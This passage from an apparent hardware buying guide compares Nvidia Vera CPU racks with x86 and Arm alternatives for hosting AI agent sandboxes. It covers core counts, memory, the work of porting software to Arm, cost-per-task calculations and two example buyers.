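The three x86 rows come from heise online, which counts 160 processors in 40 rack units of Supermicro's Twin servers. It puts their power at 75 kilowatts, although 160 processors at the 500-watt limit would draw 80 kilowatts. All three x86 racks have more cores than the Vera rack. AMD's newer Venice processors would widen the gap, because 160 of them with 256 cores each would give a rack 40,960 cores, if manufacturers can cool them at the same density.

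AMD began selling its Venice server chips in November, according to Le Monde Informatique's *AMD EPYC Venice* (2026). But the full range will not ship until 2027, according to Amir's *AMD's Venice is the first 2nm x86 server chip* (2026). A buyer who needs capacity this winter should check the delivery date of the exact model rather than rely on the family's launch date.

The Arm AGI rack uses a server processor that Arm, the British chip designer, sells under its own name. Supermicro (2026) announced the rack in June with 168 servers and up to 136 cores per processor. It can hold twice as many cores as the Vera rack, but it follows the Open Rack Wide standard, whose racks are about twice as wide as ordinary ones, so the two have almost the same number of cores per meter of floor. Supermicro's liquid-cooled AGI design for a rack of normal width holds up to 20,672 cores, slightly fewer than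 the Vera rack.

The AGI rack can hold much more memory than the Vera rack, up to about 1,000 TB (6 TB per two-processor server) compared with 384 TB. But each AGI core gets only 6 GB/s of memory bandwidth, less than half of what a Vera core gets. The AGI rack would therefore suit running many sandboxes that hold data but do little with it. Arm estimates that it delivers up to twice the performance of comparable x86 racks, but this is a vendor's projection and does not cover Vera. Supermicro has scheduled production of AGI systems for 2027, which is too late for a buyer with an urgent need.

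HPE's planned cabinet of 640 Vera processors would hold 56,320 cores, more than any rack in the table. The 256-processor rack's lower core count is therefore partly due to how Nvidia designed the rack, though Vera also has fewer cores per processor than its main rivals.

### Smaller Vera servers and other manufacturers

A buyer who wants Vera without liquid cooling can ask Supermicro for separate servers. Supermicro's ARS-122L-NR is one rack unit high and holds two Vera processors at up to 450 watts each, the same maximum as in the liquid-cooled rack. It also has eight drive bays, while the liquid-cooled rack's specification is unclear about local storage. Thirty-two of these servers make up the 64-processor air-cooled rack, so matching the liquid-cooled rack's 256 processors would take four racks and a lot more cabling. But the buyer can start with one server and add others as demand grows.

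Supermicro's ARS-222GL-NR is two rack units high and holds up to four large GPUs, but limits each Vera processor to 350 watts. It could suit a company that wants to run a modest model and its sandboxes on the same machine.

It is unclear when either server will ship. Supermicro listed both as "Coming Soon" in the summer and included air-cooled Vera systems in its October announcement, which Hartware published. But on December 2, Martin wrote that Vera had so far been available only in rack-scale products. Modal's test server shows that individual machines exist, but Modal is a partner with early access, so this doesn't show that they are on general sale.

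Supermicro's competitors also sell Nvidia's design. Tech Edition lists 18 manufacturers of Vera systems, including Dell, HPE and Lenovo. Since the processors are identical, a buyer can ask several manufacturers for quotes on the same number of cores and amount of memory and compare them directly. *HPE's Big Nvidia Vera CPU Bet* (Burke, 2026) reports that HPE's standard Vera server, the ProLiant DL394 Gen12, was due in the fall. HPE sells both Vera and x86 servers, and its head of mainstream computing, John Carter, cautioned Burke that the performance gains apply to "specific kinds of workloads".

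Companies that want Vera and GPUs in ordinary air-cooled servers can also wait for Nvidia's Vera RTX Pro line. It will come in servers two or four units high, with two or eight GPUs, in the first half of 2027.

Renting avoids the building work. Oracle already offers Vera, and Tech Edition names a dozen other cloud companies that plan to. Renting makes the most sense for a trial, for training runs lasting a few weeks, or for an operator who expects to switch to Venice or a later Nvidia chip within a year or two. A company that keeps thousands of cores busy around the clock will usually pay less by owning them.

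### Fast cores against many cores

Nvidia does not dispute that its rivals offer more cores. In *Nvidia touts Vera CPU's single-threaded performance as its agentic AI advantage*, Ferreira (2026) reports that the company presents Vera as a processor for fast single threads at scale, not for the most parallel work. In a post on fleets of agents, Nvidia argues that operators should count completed user sessions instead of cores, because an agent's steps mostly run in sequence. Its example is a 33-minute Claude Code session in which the main agent worked step by step most of the time and started parallel helpers only in bursts.

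The post also argues that slower processors waste memory. A chip with many cores can speed up a few of them by switching others off, and Nvidia counts about 8 GB of memory per inactive core as unused. That argument is convincing only if the operator ties memory to individual cores. All the cores share the server's memory, so waiting sandboxes can keep using it while some cores are off.

Nvidia estimates that a Vera core is up to 1.5 times as fast as a Venice core on four kinds of agent work. It had no Venice processor to test, so it took AMD's published overall score and divided it among the individual programs in the proportions it had measured on Turin. AMD's own figures also show that Vera's cores are faster than those of the 256-core Venice, but not faster than those of the 96-core model.

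The Turin rack has 1.36 times as many cores as the Vera rack, so the Vera rack has higher total throughput only if each of its cores is more than 1.36 times as fast. In DeepInfra's test, Vera was 1.2 times as fast as Turin in ordinary containers and 1.5 times as fast in small virtual machines. At those speeds, the Turin rack would do more work in containers and the Vera rack would do more in small virtual machines. The 192-core Turin chip has slower cores than the AMD chip in that test, which somewhat favors Vera. To match a rack of 160 Venice processors, each Vera core would need to be 1.82 times as fast as a Venice core, which is more than Nvidia claims.

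Even at equal throughput, a buyer may prefer the faster cores if users or a training job are waiting for results.

Many agents spend little of their time running commands. If Vera ran commands 1.5 times as fast for the coding agents that Zheng and colleagues measured, the agents would finish their tasks only 4–8% sooner.

Sandboxes that mostly wait are also likely to fill the memory before they use up the cores, in which case faster cores add no capacity. For this workload, the buyer should compare the price per terabyte of installed memory. An x86 server with slow cores and many memory slots could easily be the better purchase.

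### Moving software to Arm

Vera is an Arm processor, so it cannot directly run programs compiled for x86. The operator has to recompile them or obtain Arm versions from their developers. Python and JavaScript scripts run unchanged, but many of the packages they use contain compiled parts. Emulators can translate x86 instructions while a program runs, but this often makes the program several times slower, which would outweigh Vera's speed advantage.

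Most popular open-source software already has Arm versions, and cloud companies have rented out Arm servers for years. Nvidia has also shipped hundreds of thousands of standalone servers with Grace, its previous Arm processor, according to Roach (2026). Owners of those servers have probably already done much of the work of moving their software to Arm. Problems usually come from old internal programs, commercial tools whose vendor supports only x86, and security or backup software that the IT department requires on every server.

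Agents choose and install software while they work, so the operator cannot test everything in advance. If a package has no Arm version, the installer may compile it from source, which can take several minutes instead of seconds. The compilation may also fail, and the model then spends several turns looking for a workaround. An operator who measures only successful commands would miss those extra turns.

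Moving from x86 to Arm can also cause scoring errors in reinforcement learning. An agent's correct solution can get a low score because a test that passes on x86 fails on Arm, for example when the test expects a particular file name or an exact rounding of a number. Developers can catch most of these cases by running the known correct solution to every task on Vera and removing or repairing the tasks that fail.

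Rebuilding the task images takes little machine time. If a lab has 20,000 images and each takes ten minutes to rebuild on four cores, the job needs about 13,300 core-hours, or 36 minutes on the full rack if storage can keep up. The engineers' labor costs more. If 5% of the images fail and an engineer needs half an hour to fix each one, the repairs take 500 hours, or about three months of one person's work.

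EconoTimes describes the same kind of work at Modal, which has historically run on x86 machines. Modal has to change its infrastructure and how it builds its software images. It will keep its Intel and AMD processors. Its chief executive, Erik Bernhardsson, told Reuters that the company would choose whichever hardware performs best for a job.

A mixed fleet like Modal's reduces the risk of the move, since a job that fails on Arm can go back to x86. But the operator has to build and store two versions of each image, and the scheduler has to track which jobs can run where. A sandbox suspended on an x86 server cannot resume on a Vera one. Spare capacity is also harder to share, because idle Vera cores cannot run x86-only jobs.

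For ordinary companies, habit may be as big an obstacle as software. C.R. Howdyshell, who heads the systems integrator Advizex, told Martin that enterprise customers set technical standards and stay with them, which makes Vera "a heavier lift initially". AMD (2026) appeals to this habit in its marketing for Venice, stressing compatibility with existing x86 software and five earlier generations of the platform. That compatibility should matter to a company with hundreds of old applications, but much less to a lab whose sandboxes run current open-source tools.

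### From measurement to order

A company can start by measuring its agents' workload on the servers it already has. For at least a week, including a busy period, it can record how much processor time and memory each sandbox uses, how many sandboxes run at once, and how long agents wait for commands to finish compared with how long they wait for the model. It should also log which programs the agents install, to identify early any that may have problems on Arm.

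The sizing formula uses these numbers to identify what limits capacity. If the limit is processor time, Vera is worth testing. If memory runs out first, adding memory to the existing servers may solve the problem for much less money. If most of the delay comes from the model or from outside websites, no CPU will help much.

The next step is a trial on one Vera server. Supermicro advertises free remote testing through its JumpStart program on the product pages for both air-cooled Vera models, but a buyer has to ask whether the Vera machines are available there yet. A buyer could also rent from Oracle. DeepInfra's replay of recorded agent work is a good model for the test. Because a buyer pays for whole processors, the test should also compare whole processors with all their cores in use.

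The test settings need to match the planned rack. A result from the 350-watt server would understate the performance of a rack running at 450 watts, and a result at 450 watts would overstate that of a rack limited to 250 by the building's power supply. The one-unit server's listed DPU option is the older BlueField-3 card, so the server probably can't be used to test Sentry, which needs a BlueField-4. It helps to decide before testing what result would justify the purchase, such as 30% more completed tasks per processor than the best x86 alternative, with no more than 2% of tasks failing on Arm.

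The site check can run alongside the trial, because it takes longer and can rule out the rack by itself. If the building has no liquid cooling, the comparison should include the cost of adding it and the months that would take.

The final comparison is the cost per completed task:

cost per task = total yearly cost ÷ tasks completed per year

The yearly cost includes electricity, cooling, space, support, engineers' work to move software to Arm, and the purchase price spread over the rack's useful life. For reinforcement learning, it should also include the GPU time lost to waiting. A task that fails once and then succeeds counts as one completed task but uses resources twice.

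The rack has no public price, so this example relies on assumptions. Suppose the rack costs $5 million and lasts four years, and all other costs come to $350,000 a year. The total is $1.6 million a year. If each task needs 90 seconds of processor time and the cores are busy 75% of the time, the rack completes 5.9 billion tasks a year at about 0.03 cents each. At 15% utilization, each task costs five times as much. Most buyers can probably reduce the cost per task more by keeping the rack busy than by choosing a different processor.

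If the same task takes 126 seconds on the Turin rack, 1.4 times as long as on the Vera rack, the Turin rack's 30,720 cores complete 5.8 billion tasks a year at the same utilization. The two racks' annual output is then practically equal, so the cheaper one is the better purchase unless finishing individual tasks faster is valuable in itself.

At $1.6 million a year, the rack costs about 0.8 cents per core-hour, whether or not anyone uses the cores. If a cloud company charged 3 cents per core-hour and billed only for actual use, renting would be cheaper for an operator who needs fewer than about 6,000 cores on average.

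AMD's prices give a rough check on Supermicro's quote. TechSpot's *AMD's new Epyc Venice lineup starts at $700* (2026) lists the 256-core model at $14,904, though AMD has not finalized its prices. By AMD's benchmark, one Vera processor does 45% as much work as that model, so it would offer equal value at about $6,700, or $1.7 million for 256. Nvidia's claim of 1.5 times the speed per core would raise the total to about $2 million. A buyer who values quick responses could reasonably pay more.

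Memory may cost as much as the processors. At an assumed $10 per gigabyte, the recommended 200 TB would cost $2 million and the maximum 384 TB $3.8 million. Burke reports that server buyers face rising memory prices and supply constraints, although Nvidia promises that supply will not be a problem for Vera. The quote should list memory separately and include how long the price is valid.

### A buyer for whom the rack fits

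For example, an AI lab might train coding agents on four NVL72 racks (288 GPUs). Each training batch has 1,024 tasks with 16 attempts each. Every attempt runs in its own sandbox, so a batch needs 16,384 sandboxes, and most of them compile and test programs at about the same time. At one core and 8 GB of memory per sandbox, the batch uses 73% of the Vera rack's cores and 131 TB of its memory. The lab's data hall already has liquid cooling and a free position for another rack of the same type.

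On the lab's x86 servers, GPUs wait for commands during 15% of each training step. In a trial, Vera runs the commands 1.5 times as fast, which shortens the step by 5%. That gives the lab as much extra training as adding about 15 GPUs would, so Vera can be worth buying even if it costs more than an x86 rack of equal throughput. Nearly all of the lab's images rebuild for Arm without changes, and the few x86-only tasks can stay on the old servers.

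This lab should order the rack if Supermicro can commit to a delivery date and its quote is competitive with those of other Vera manufacturers. A dense x86 rack would probably have been the better choice if many of the lab's tasks had failed on Arm, or if its attempts already overlapped enough that its GPUs were rarely idle.

### A buyer for whom it does not

An insurance company plans to run 6,000 office agents at busy times. The agents read documents, fill in forms and query internal systems, so each sandbox uses a core only 5% of the time and needs 1.5 GB of memory. The company needs 400 cores at 75% utilization and 9 TB of memory, which is less than 2% of the Vera rack's cores and less than 5% of its recommended memory. With ten times as many agents, it would still use only 18% of the cores and 45% of the memory.

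The agents' delays come mostly from the model and the company's databases, so faster cores would save users very little time. Several internal tools run only on x86, and the data center has no liquid cooling. Eight ordinary x86 servers with 1.5 TB of memory each would hold all 6,000 agents, with two servers to spare. If the company later wants to try Vera for its software developers, it can rent a few processors or buy a single air-cooled server.
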